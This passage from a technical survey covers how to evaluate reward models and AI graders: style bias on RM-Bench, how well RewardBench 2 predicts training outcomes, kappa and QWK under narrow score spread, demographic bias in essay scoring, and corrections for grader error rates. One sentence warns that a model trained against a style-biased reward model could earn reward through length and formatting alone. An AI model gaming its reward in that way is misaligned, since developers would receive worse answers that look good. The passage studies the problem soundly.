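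The abstract reports that even state-of-the-art models average only 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing. That figure is actually one model's accuracy on hard comparisons. The model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, had the highest overall average at 70.1%. The finding that leading reward models can do worse than guessing still holds, because 13 of the top 20 scored below 50% on hard comparisons. Skywork scored 28.4% on hard maths and 30.7% on hard code.

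A simple model helps to interpret these scores. Suppose that being correct adds q to an answer's reward and having the richer style adds s, both measured in standard deviations of the random error in the difference between two rewards. Then

easy = Φ(q + s), normal = Φ(q), hard = Φ(q − s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. Hard accuracy falls below 50% when s is larger than q. The easy and hard accuracies are enough to estimate both, and the normal accuracy provides a check. For the top model, q is 0.57 and s is 0.66, which predicts a normal accuracy of 72%. The actual figure was 74.7%.

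Some newer models do better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a hard accuracy of 70.1% for a model trained on a much larger and more carefully selected set of preferences. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model on an older public dataset and got 42.4%. They then reweighted the training examples with the explicit aim of doing better on hard comparisons and worse on easy ones.

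| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | q | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 | 0.35 | −0.16 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Wang and colleagues, original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
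| Wang and colleagues, new weights | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

BTRM and SOLAR have almost the same average, but BTRM strongly prefers rich formatting and SOLAR slightly prefers plain answers. The two models from Wang and colleagues also have nearly equal averages, but reweighting raised hard accuracy by 14.2 points and lowered easy accuracy by 14.0. It removed about two-thirds of the style preference and slightly reduced sensitivity to correctness, according to the estimates in the table. Because the method used RM-Bench itself to choose the weights, the gain needs confirmation on other data. The reweighted model scored 1.4 points lower than the original on another benchmark, RewardBench 2.

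Which of the two models is better depends on where a developer uses it. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that the longer response is preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets. On a mix of 60% easy and 40% hard comparisons, the original model would score 69.5% and the reweighted one 66.8%. But a language model trained against the original could learn to earn reward through length and formatting alone, and its wrong answers would then increasingly resemble those in the hard comparisons.

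Many readers will see only the average. Two papers from November 2026, *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* and *RightDiff*, describe their RM-Bench results as accuracy for each subject averaged over the difficulty levels, which is the benchmark's official convention.

### RewardBench 2 and the range of models tested

A benchmark score is useful to developers if it predicts what happens when they use the reward model. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the performance of language models trained with the reward models, but they tested only four reward models (p = 0.07). Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this on a much larger scale in *RewardBench 2*.

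RewardBench 2 replaces RewardBench, a collection of response pairs on which leading models had little room left to improve. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) also points out that models can identify the right answer in many of RewardBench's maths pairs by its formatting, because right and wrong solutions present the final result differently. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains, most of them new questions from real users. In five of the domains, the reward model must pick the one right answer from four.

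Models score about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark. The format could account for most of the drop, because choosing among four answers is harder than comparing two, though the questions may well be harder too. *RMGAP* (2026) shows a similar effect when both formats use the same material. The best of its 24 reward models scored 70.0% on pairs and 49.3% when choosing among all the candidates.

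Domain weights can also change how models rank. RewardBench 2 gives its six domains equal weight, although they range from 102 to 495 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 79.5 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 78.4. If every prompt counted equally, Gemini would score about 80.4 and the Skywork model about 84.4. Gemini is better at maths and at following precise instructions, but the Skywork model is better in the larger domains, which would then count for more.

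To measure how well the benchmark predicts performance in best-of-n selection, Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring answer to each question. Across the reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result on the seven tests.

The reward models varied widely in quality, which raises the correlation. The answers did too, because Malik and colleagues deliberately chose a fairly weak model to write them. Stronger models were right too often, which left the reward models less to choose between.

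They published individual results for 17 reward models, which allow a rough check of what remains among the better ones. Three of the 17 were weak models that they had intentionally trained on reversed preferences, with benchmark scores of 6 to 41. The other 14 scored between 50 and 73. These are the correlations between benchmark score and later performance, calculated from the published figures:

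| Use of the reward model | All 17 | Without the three weak models |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 answers | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.72 | −0.72 |

Range restriction explains the first row. Removing the three weak models shrinks the spread of benchmark scores to 36% of what it was, and the formula then predicts a correlation of 0.63. The benchmark seems about as informative for best-of-n selection as before, but there is less variation left to predict.

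For reinforcement learning, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.35, but the actual correlation was −0.72. Malik and colleagues used each reward model to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with the PPO algorithm. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Nine of the reward models came from the Tulu family and had trained on similar prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 50 to 69, but all nine raised the language model's average to between 59.5 and 60.7. Among these nine, benchmark scores and the resulting averages had a correlation of −0.26, but the averages varied so little that there were hardly any differences to predict.

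The other five reward models had a different base model or had been trained on different prompts. Language models trained with these five did worse, even though they included the three reward models with the highest benchmark scores. The reward model with the highest score, 72.6, raised the average only to 54.5, so a developer who picked it from the leaderboard would have gained almost nothing. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a base model that matches the language model being trained.

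They present the benchmark as a minimum requirement for reinforcement learning, and their data support this. The three weak reward models led to averages of 38.0 to 56.4, so the benchmark can identify reward models that are bad enough to do harm.

### What counts as a hard comparison

These studies define difficulty by the size of the quality gap, by whether an answer is objectively correct, or by whether the worse answer has the more appealing style. Other studies use disagreement among human raters, which requires several ratings of each item.

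Grouping pairs by quality gap shows how small a difference a judge can detect, which developers need to know when comparing similar systems. The gap must be measured by something other than the judge's own scores, or the grouping is circular. Zheng and colleagues used the difference between two models' win rates, but this only roughly indicates the gap in an individual pair, since a strong model sometimes gives a poor answer. A judge may also score low on close pairs partly because the human labels are noisy.

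Labels based on objective correctness avoid this problem. If a program has verified which answer is right, a wrong verdict is the judge's mistake, however close the two answers look. But most advice, writing and conversation has no verifiable answer, so these labels can't cover it. They also don't guarantee that a comparison is hard. Tan and colleagues note that the strongest model scored up to 97% on RewardBench's maths and coding pairs, possibly because many reward models had trained on some of the same data.

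The hard comparisons in RM-Bench contain the same mistakes as the easy ones and differ only in style, so style explains the difference in accuracy between them. Style and quality are harder to separate in ordinary benchmark data. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict for any of their 21 judges on MT-Bench, but those answers varied in quality as well as length. Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons is easy to misread by itself, because a judge that always chose the plainer answer would score 100% on them and 0% on the easy ones.

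A judge's accuracy under one definition of a hard comparison can be a poor guide to its accuracy under another. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B got 76.8% of JudgeBench's 56 maths pairs right, where one model had written both answers in its usual style. It got 28.4% right on RM-Bench's hard maths comparisons, where the wrong answer was longer or better formatted.

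## Graders of student work and scores with little spread

Benchmarks of hard comparisons deliberately lower a judge's accuracy by leaving out easy comparisons. A validation sample can also unintentionally lower a judge's correlation and kappa if nearly all of its items deserve the same mark. Graders of exams and essays often face this problem, because most students in a class may perform at a similar level.

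### Ten maths answers and four Japanese ones

In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions*, Takami, Tateisi and colleagues (2026) gave 11 AI models the ninth-grade questions from Japan's 2022 national assessment. Two of the researchers marked the models' answers to the 24 open-ended questions (ten in science, ten in maths and four in Japanese) as right or wrong, and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, marked the same answers.

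The two human raters agreed on 70% of GPT-5's maths answers, yet their kappa was 0. Takami and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance between right and wrong answers. Their published figures imply, more specifically, that one rater accepted all ten answers and the other accepted seven. This is the only split that gives a kappa of 0 when the raters accept 85% of the answers on average and disagree on three of the ten. When one rater gives every answer the same label, observed agreement and chance agreement both equal the proportion of answers to which the other rater gave that label, here 70%, so kappa is 0 however carefully the other rater works.

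For Claude 3.7 Sonnet's maths answers, the raters again accepted 85% on average but disagreed on only one answer, and kappa was 0.62. Both raters marked all four of Gemma 3's Japanese answers as wrong, so they agreed completely. Chance agreement was also 100%, so the formula for kappa divides by zero.

A sample need not be this small or this lopsided to have a misleading kappa. Suppose two raters each mark 90% of answers correct. By chance they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. If they actually agree on 85%, then

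κ = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17

If each had marked half the answers correct, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% would give a kappa of 0.70.

The 0.17 does contain a real warning. Out of 200 answers, each rater would mark 20 wrong, but they would agree on only five of those. Anyone who needs a grader to find the wrong answers should take that seriously. But kappa also falls when the grader's accuracy stays the same. Here is a grader that correctly marks 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones:

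| Share of answers that are right | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.59 |
| 98% | 90% | 0.24 |

A kappa from a class where nearly everyone passed is therefore not comparable with one from a class where half the students failed.

Takami and colleagues also checked GPT-4o as a judge. For each subject, they correlated the share of each model's answers that GPT-4o accepted with the share that people accepted. The last two columns below, calculated from their published scores, show the average error in percentage points for GPT-4o and for a program that always guesses the human average for the subject.

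| Subject | Correlation | Judge's error | Constant guess's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.90 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Maths | 0.60 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| Japanese | 0 | 13.6 | 4.5 |

In Japanese, human raters accepted 25% of the answers from each of eight of the 11 models. The judge accepted no answers from the other three, which makes the correlation exactly zero. Without the two open-weight models, the correlation is −0.60, but that figure depends on two verdicts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 37.5% instead of 25% because one rater accepted an answer that the other rejected. If both raters had rejected those two answers, all nine remaining models would have had the same human score, and the correlation would have been undefined.

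The judge's average error was smaller in Japanese than in maths, so a correlation of zero exaggerates how badly it did. But it still did much worse than a constant guess, and for three models it rejected an answer that both human graders had accepted. Four questions are too few to show how well GPT-4o grades Japanese.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

For essay scales with several points, researchers usually report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which counts a two-point difference four times as much as a one-point difference.

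QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the two scores of an essay) / (the same average after shuffling one set of scores among the essays)

Expanding the squares gives

QWK = 2 Cov(J, H) / (Var(J) + Var(H) + (mean of J − mean of H)²)

If the judge's scores have the same average and spread as the human scores, QWK equals the Pearson correlation. Otherwise QWK is closer to zero than the correlation is. The judge that scored four answers two points too low has a correlation of 1 but a QWK of 0.62. A judge whose scores have the same average as the human scores and a correlation of 0.80 with them, but only half their spread, has a QWK of 0.64.

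Like a correlation, QWK falls when the human scores have less spread, even if the judge's errors stay the same size. For the earlier judge whose errors had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, QWK is 0.78 when the human scores have a standard deviation of 2, 0.47 when it is 1, and 0.18 when it is 0.5. If the errors follow a bell curve, their average size is about 1.2 points in all three samples.

QWK can also be respectable when fewer than half of the scores match exactly. In *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B score schoolchildren's stories from 0 to 4. With one prompt, its scores for sixth-graders had a QWK of 0.70 with the human scores. Only 43% matched exactly, but about 91% were within one point. Two trained human raters gave the same score about 91% of the time and had a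 QWK of 0.96.

### Acceptance rules for essay scoring

The 0.70 in that example is a conventional threshold from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012), which covers the use of automated scores alongside human ones in high-stakes tests. Under its guidelines, the QWK between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two human raters. The machine's average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average, and within 0.10 for each subgroup of test takers.

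The prompt with a QWK of 0.70 passes the first rule but fails the second, because it is 0.26 below the human raters. Xiong and colleagues did much better with a redesigned prompt that explained how several example stories were scored. Its QWK was 0.81, 0.85 and 0.89 in grades 6, 7 and 8, compared with 0.96, 0.94 and 0.95 for the human raters. It passes the second rule in grades 7 and 8, but not in grade 6.

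A fixed threshold of 0.70 is harder to meet when a sample's scores have little spread. The comparison with human raters is fairer, because low spread reduces their agreement too. The limit on average differences also depends on spread, because it is measured in standard deviations. A gap of 0.1 points is 0.1 standard deviations when the human scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, but 0.2 when their standard deviation is half a point.

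*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 65 studies that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025. In the 38 studies for which it recorded QWK, values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and many were below the 0.70 mark. Another 22 studies had correlations between 0.05 and 0.91. Results also varied widely within studies. In one, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, prompt and dataset.

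The synthesis does not give an overall average, because studies used different statistics and some reported only their best result. Agreement tended to be higher on standard public datasets than on smaller classroom tasks. Language models may be worse at classroom work, but the scores in the classroom samples may also have had less spread. The synthesis has no figures on spread that could separate these explanations.

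### Telling a poor grader from a narrow sample

Three other figures can help explain a low QWK or correlation: the spread of the human marks, the average size of the grader's errors, and the agreement between two people who marked the same work. Suppose two people's ratings each contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. Their ratings will have a correlation of 0.80 if the true quality of the work has a standard deviation of 2 points, but only 0.20 if it has a standard deviation of half a point. A grader with a correlation of 0.20 would do as well as a person on the work with the smaller spread, but far worse than a person on the work with the larger spread.

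Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, report a result that the spread of scores does not explain. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities on a scale from 0 to 100. Corsi and colleagues used a fifth of the assignments to choose prompts and tested the models on the rest.

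| University | Standard deviation of human marks | Best QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 8.6 | 0.616 |
| Nottingham | 6.8 | 0.420 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 11.2 | 0.345 |

Low spread may account for part of the drop from Cambridge to Nottingham. But Manchester Metropolitan had the widest spread and the lowest agreement, the opposite of what range restriction would produce. The models must have followed the human marks less closely there. All three models also pulled marks towards the middle, marking the weakest assignments too high and the strongest too low. Because they shared this error, averaging their marks did not remove it.

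Corsi and colleagues could not measure how well human markers agreed on the same assignments, because each assignment had a single agreed mark. They relied instead on published studies of university marking, in which correlations between markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. That range is too wide to show whether the best model at Cambridge, with a rank correlation of 0.67, was as good as a second marker or much worse.

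Absolute error can also show that a problem is real. In *ChatGPT for Automated Grading of Short Answer Questions in Mechanical Ventilation*, Jade and Yartsev (2025) compared ChatGPT's marks with an expert's on 557 answers from a postgraduate medical course. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was only 0.086. The ICC is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the items being scored, so a class of similar students could produce a low value. But ChatGPT's marks averaged 1.34 points out of 10 below the expert's, and more than 60% differed from the expert's by over a point. A version of the ICC that ignores a constant offset was still only 0.27. Errors this large would matter however similar the students were. However, the study had only one human marker, so it cannot show how much a second expert would have differed.

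### Six tasks in one reliability figure

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the opposite combination of low agreement and small errors. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. These are the results on a scale from 0 to 5:

| Benchmark | ICC, people and models | Average difference in points | Reliability of 12 people | Reliability of 6 models |
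|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 0.905 | 0.51 | 0.978 | 0.969 |
| MoralChoice (moral judgments) | 0.891 | 0.48 | 0.949 | 0.957 |
| ToxiGen (toxic language) | 0.862 | 0.65 | 0.953 | 0.963 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.50 | 0.930 | 0.573 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.565 | 0.79 | 0.881 | 0.820 |
| MT-Bench (open questions) | 0.517 | 0.43 | 0.899 | 0.632 |
| All six together | 0.853 | 0.56 | 0.957 | 0.944 |

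The second and third columns compare the average human score of each item with the average model score. MT-Bench had the lowest agreement but also the smallest average difference, which suggests that its 25 items had similar scores. TruthfulQA also had low agreement, but its average difference was the largest of the six, so a narrow range of scores is a less likely explanation for the low agreement there.

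The last two columns show how reliable each panel's average score is. On MT-Bench the human panel reached 0.899, so the benchmark's items differed in ways that people could consistently detect. Part of the human advantage comes from having twice as many raters. By the standard formula for panel size, six of these people would have a reliability of about 0.82, still well above the six models' 0.63. The narrow range therefore explains only part of the models' low reliability.

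The pooled reliability of 0.944 doesn't show any of this, because large score differences between the tasks raise it. Li, Zhao and colleagues call this a "reliability illusion". The relevant figure for a developer who wants a judge for summaries is 0.573.

### Differences between groups of writers

Pooled figures can also hide unfairness to particular groups of writers. If a grader scores 5% of essays half a point too high and has no bias on the rest, its overall average is only 0.025 points too high. That would be well within the limit of 0.15 standard deviations on any normal essay scale, and the correlation would hardly change.

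Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL English test and the GRE graduate admission test, found such differences in its own program, e-rater. In *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012) compared e-rater's scores with human ones by gender, ethnicity and country. According to The Hechinger Report's account of the findings, e-rater tended to inflate the TOEFL scores of students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Some of these students may have memorised well-structured paragraphs that human raters could see were off topic.

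In a 2014 chapter with the same title, Bridgeman and colleagues report that average e-rater and human scores on the GRE were almost identical for most groups. But e-rater scored essays from mainland China much higher than people did. This puzzled the researchers because they saw no such difference for other Asian countries, or even for Taiwan.

A later ETS study, *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018), suggests that human raters applied conditional rules, while e-rater added up weighted features of the text. In a weighted sum, strength in some features can offset a fault that a human rater would treat as decisive.

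ETS limited the harm by using e-rater only as a check on the human score. If the two scores differed by more than a set threshold, another person rated the essay. But overall agreement was still a poor guide to how well e-rater worked. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Attali, Williamson and colleagues (2014) introduced a bias to simulate training the program on less able test takers. More essays needed another human rating, but agreement on the overall writing score increased, probably because of those extra ratings.

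The gap between a language model's scores and human scores can also vary by student group. In an unpublished 2024 study described by The Hechinger Report, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o score 13,121 essays by American students on a scale of 1 to 6. GPT-4o's scores averaged 2.8, compared with 3.7 for human raters. The gap was larger for Asian American students, whose essays averaged 3.2 from GPT-4o and 4.3 from human raters.

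GPT-4o's scores are compressed towards the low end of the scale, which could explain the extra penalty for Asian American students. GPT-4o gave the top score to only three essays, while human graders gave it to 732, and Asian American students had the highest human scores. Their average was 0.6 points above the overall average when people graded and 0.4 points above it when GPT-4o did. A grader that ignored the writer's background but raised its score by only two-thirds of a point for each additional human point would produce the same pattern. Such a grader would still disadvantage strong writers, but correcting the scale for everyone would fix this.

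Compression can also help a group by raising its scores. *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) describes a scorer that overrated lower-scoring minority groups, probably because it pulled its predictions towards the overall average.

Researchers can separate compression from bias against a group by comparing essays with the same human score. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) attempted this with a version of Google's Gemma 3 fine-tuned to score essays. The model scored 12,100 TOEFL essays by speakers of 11 languages, and Gayed sorted its scores into the same low, medium and high bands that ETS had published for the essays. The overall QWK was 0.702, just above the conventional pass mark. The model's band matched ETS's for 78% of essays and was at most one band off for 99.98%.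 The second figure means very little, because a program that put every essay in the medium band would get 100%.

The human raters put 61% of German speakers' essays in the high band, but only 17% of Japanese speakers'. An overall comparison of the two groups would therefore mix up native language and writing quality. Gayed compared essays within each band and found that the model consistently scored speakers of European languages higher than speakers of East Asian languages.

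That is stronger evidence of bias than a difference in overall averages, but the bands are wide. The medium band covers human scores of 2.5, 3 and 3.5, and a group with many high-band essays probably also has more essays at 3.5 than at 2.5. Some of the gap within each band could therefore reflect real differences in quality. The public dataset contains only the bands, so finding out how much would require the original human scores or new ratings of the same essays.

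## Yes-or-no graders whose errors cancel in the total

An essay grader that pulls every mark towards the middle can get the average right while getting most essays wrong. Yes-or-no graders have the same weakness. Developers use them to estimate a rate, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct. When the passes are counted, each false positive (a wrong answer that passes) cancels a false negative (a right answer that fails).

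Suppose a grader has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.80, so it passes 80% of right answers and fails 80% of wrong ones. Here are its results on 1,000 answers from three different models:

| True pass rate | Right answers it fails | Wrong answers it passes | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 180 | 26% |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 90% | 180 | 20 | 74% |

The grader makes 200 mistakes on each model, so its accuracy is always 80%. Its total is exactly right for the second model and 16 points off for the other two.

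Write θ for the base rate, here the true pass rate, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity. The reported rate is

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

The errors cancel only when θ = (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp). That is 50% for this grader, and 80% for one with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. If the validation sample has a base rate near this point, the grader's total will look very accurate, but its error will grow as models get better or worse.

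The same equation shows that the grader understates improvement. When θ changes, p changes by only Se + Sp − 1 times as much, a factor statisticians call Youden's index. It is 0.6 here, so a model that improves from 50% to 90% appears to gain 24 points instead of 40.

### Twenty-four mistakes in 201 verdicts

In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) measured how often language models recommend products that do not exist. The models suggested films from MovieLens, businesses from Yelp and toys from Amazon. Because one item can have several names, Ravikumar had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether each suggested title matched a catalogue entry, and checked 201 of its verdicts by hand.

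The judge wrongly accepted 8 titles and wrongly rejected 16. Its estimate of the share of real titles was therefore too low by 8 in 201, or 4.0 percentage points, although 11.9% of its verdicts were wrong. The published rates imply these counts for each catalogue:

| Catalogue | Titles | False positives | False negatives | Error in the rate | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 43 | 0 | 1 | −2.3 points | 2.3% |
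| Yelp | 80 | 0 | 6 | −7.5 points | 7.5% |
| Amazon | 78 | 8 | 9 | −1.3 points | 21.8% |
| All | 201 | 8 | 16 | −4.0 points | 11.9% |

The judge's estimate of the share of real titles was most accurate on Amazon, even though its individual verdicts were least accurate there. Its sensitivity on Amazon was 0.76 and its specificity 0.80, much like the grader in the worked example. About 47% of the sampled Amazon titles were real, close to the 45% at which this judge's errors would cancel exactly. If a better recommender produced 90% real titles, the same judge would mark only about 70% as real.

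Correcting each catalogue's rate by the pooled error also works poorly. Adding 4.0 points would leave the Yelp rate 3.5 points too low and the Amazon rate 2.7 points too high.

Ravikumar chose the judge for its small net error because the study reports rates. Judges are more often chosen by F1 score, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN count true positives, false positives and false negatives. F1 does not measure whether the two kinds of error cancel. A program that accepted every title would have an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for exact text matching, but it would overstate the share of real titles by 36 points.

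Ravikumar could see the judge's verdicts while labelling for the check, which may have made the judge look more accurate than it was.

### Errors that differ between two conditions

Many studies report a difference between two rates, such as how often a model makes things up with and without pressure from the user. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both conditions, the difference shrinks but keeps its direction. If they differ between conditions, the grader can report a difference that does not exist. Suppose 30% of responses contain a false claim in both conditions, and the grader catches 90% of those. If it also flags 3% of the responses without a false claim in one condition and 15% in the other, it will report rates of 29.1% and 37.5%.

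Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, looked for this in a test of six language models. The models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, and then received follow-up prompts with varying amounts of pressure. An automatic scorer marked whether each response made an unsupported claim, using fixed rules and, for unclear cases, a language-model judge.

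On a balanced sample of 288 responses the scorer had an F1 of 0.916. Its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% in one condition to 33.3% in another. The error in a reported difference is

(FP share − FN share in the first condition) − (FP share − FN share in the second)

where each share is out of all responses in that condition. With 48 responses per condition, the scorer's net error ran from −4.2 to +14.6 points.

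Crayton then compared conditions on 300 matched cases. When the follow-up expressed confidence in the model's knowledge, the scorer's rate of unsupported claims was 9.3 points higher than after a neutral request to reconsider. By the reference labels, the increase was only 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to 7.8. A stronger prompt, which also insisted that the thing existed, still raised the rate by the reference labels, by 7.0 points compared with 11.3 according to the scorer.

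The reference labels came from another language model, Mistral Large 3, so the study shows disagreement between automatic scorers rather than error against human judgment. The lowest and highest false positive rates are based on 1 in 38 and 7 in 21 responses, and the differences between the six conditions were not statistically significant. The matched cases provide stronger evidence, because the scorer's overstatement there was 7.0 points, with an interval of 1.3 to 12.8.

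The make-up of the sample mattered here too. On 550 responses chosen to include many difficult ones, the same scorer's F1 was 0.669.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives an example with human reference labels and a numerical scale. Six language models scored 860 essays by students learning English, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the averages had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human scores, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement. A statistical test on the models' scores found a difference in quality between the four topics (p = 0.0002). Testing for the same difference in the human scores of all 860 essays gave p = 0.47. The models had overrated essays about being busy by 0.15 points and underrated those about distance learning by 0.06. This bias between topics is much like the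 biases between groups of essay writers.

A higher kappa reduces this danger for yes-or-no judges but does not remove it. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still led to a false finding about 37% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%.

### When the thing being counted is rare

Even a small error rate can greatly distort the count of a rare event. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views going to content that breaks its rules. They consider a true rate of 0.1% and a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content.

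In a million views, 1,000 are of violating content. A judge with 90% sensitivity flags 900 of those and 999 of the others, so the measured rate is 0.19%, nearly double the true rate of 0.1%. More than half of the flags are false. The judge's accuracy is 99.89%, slightly below the 99.90% of a program that never flags anything.

Sensitivity has little effect on the measured rate by comparison. Catching every violation would only raise it from 0.19% to 0.20%. The false positives also make progress look smaller than it is. If the platform halved the true rate, the measured rate would fall by only 24%.

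Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives. It has people check a random subsample and normally publishes the uncorrected rate. It corrects the rate when the estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the judge's bias relative to human reviewers approaches the smallest change the measurement can reliably detect. Checking a false positive rate this small takes many labels. Even if people reviewed 3,000 acceptable items and found no false flags, they could say with 95% confidence only that the false positive rate was below about 0.1%.

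False flags do more damage when someone has to act on each one. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports that at MagicSchool, an educational AI company, a false positive rate as low as 1% was enough to make the real failures hard to find and overwhelm the analysts reviewing the flags.

### A quality gate that found no failures

The opposite error is a grader that misses most problems. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. People read its conversations in full and compared the problems they found with those caught by an automatic quality gate, which passes or fails each conversation. In one batch, the gate caught two of nine recurring problems. In a batch of 100 conversations, it passed them all, although people confirmed 23 distinct defects. Across batches, the gate caught about 18% of the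 problems people found.

This figure reflects the gate more than the language-model judge inside the system. The gate did not use the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or order confirmation, but the judge had only three categories to score and filed 113 of them under "brand voice".

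A gate this insensitive could still give the right total defect rate. If 10% of conversations had a defect and the gate caught a fifth of those, it would produce a total of 10% as long as it also failed 8.9% of the sound conversations. Four out of five conversations it failed would then be false alarms.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A developer who knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity can solve the earlier equation for the true rate:

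θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the grader in the worked example, a reported 74% becomes (0.74 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 90%. On Ravikumar's Amazon data, the correction undoes the shrinkage and so widens the gap between the best and worst models from 11.7 to 21.0 points.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the correction for AI judges, along with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the graded sample and the human labels. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same equation to adjust a threshold, which is useful for behavioural tests with a fixed pass mark. For example, if a model's true failure rate must stay below 5%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity for detecting failures are both 0.80, the measured failure rate must stay below 0.20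 + 0.60 × 0.05, or 23%, before allowing for uncertainty.

The correction lets the base rate change but assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They may not, because they are averages over easy and hard cases. Suppose a grader passes 90% of right answers, and rejects 95% of obviously wrong answers but only 50% of plausible wrong ones. Its specificity on an even mix of the two kinds of wrong answer is 72.5%. A newer model might make fewer obvious mistakes, so that 90% of its wrong answers are plausible. If 80% of its answers are right, the grader passes 81% of them all, and the correction changes this nearly correct figure to 86%.

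Dividing by Youden's index also magnifies every error in the numerator. When the index is 0.1, an error of 2 points in the reported rate becomes 20 points in the corrected one. At an index of zero, the grader's verdicts are unrelated to the truth and the formula is undefined.

Even with a good judge, correcting for its errors using a small sample of labels can produce impossible or imprecise estimates. In Ravikumar's MovieLens sample, the judge rejected one of 40 real titles and all three invented ones, for an estimated sensitivity of 0.975 and a specificity of 1. It accepted more than 97.5% of the titles from three of the four models, so their corrected rates of invented titles were below zero. Crayton had 48 labelled responses per condition, and the correction reduced the estimated effect of the stronger prompt from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

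The formula also cannot recover the true defect rate from a gate that never fails a conversation. In that case p is zero, so the corrected rate is zero or negative whatever the true rate is.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the pass rate without estimating the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Gao and colleagues' correction for translation metrics applies PPI to differences between systems.

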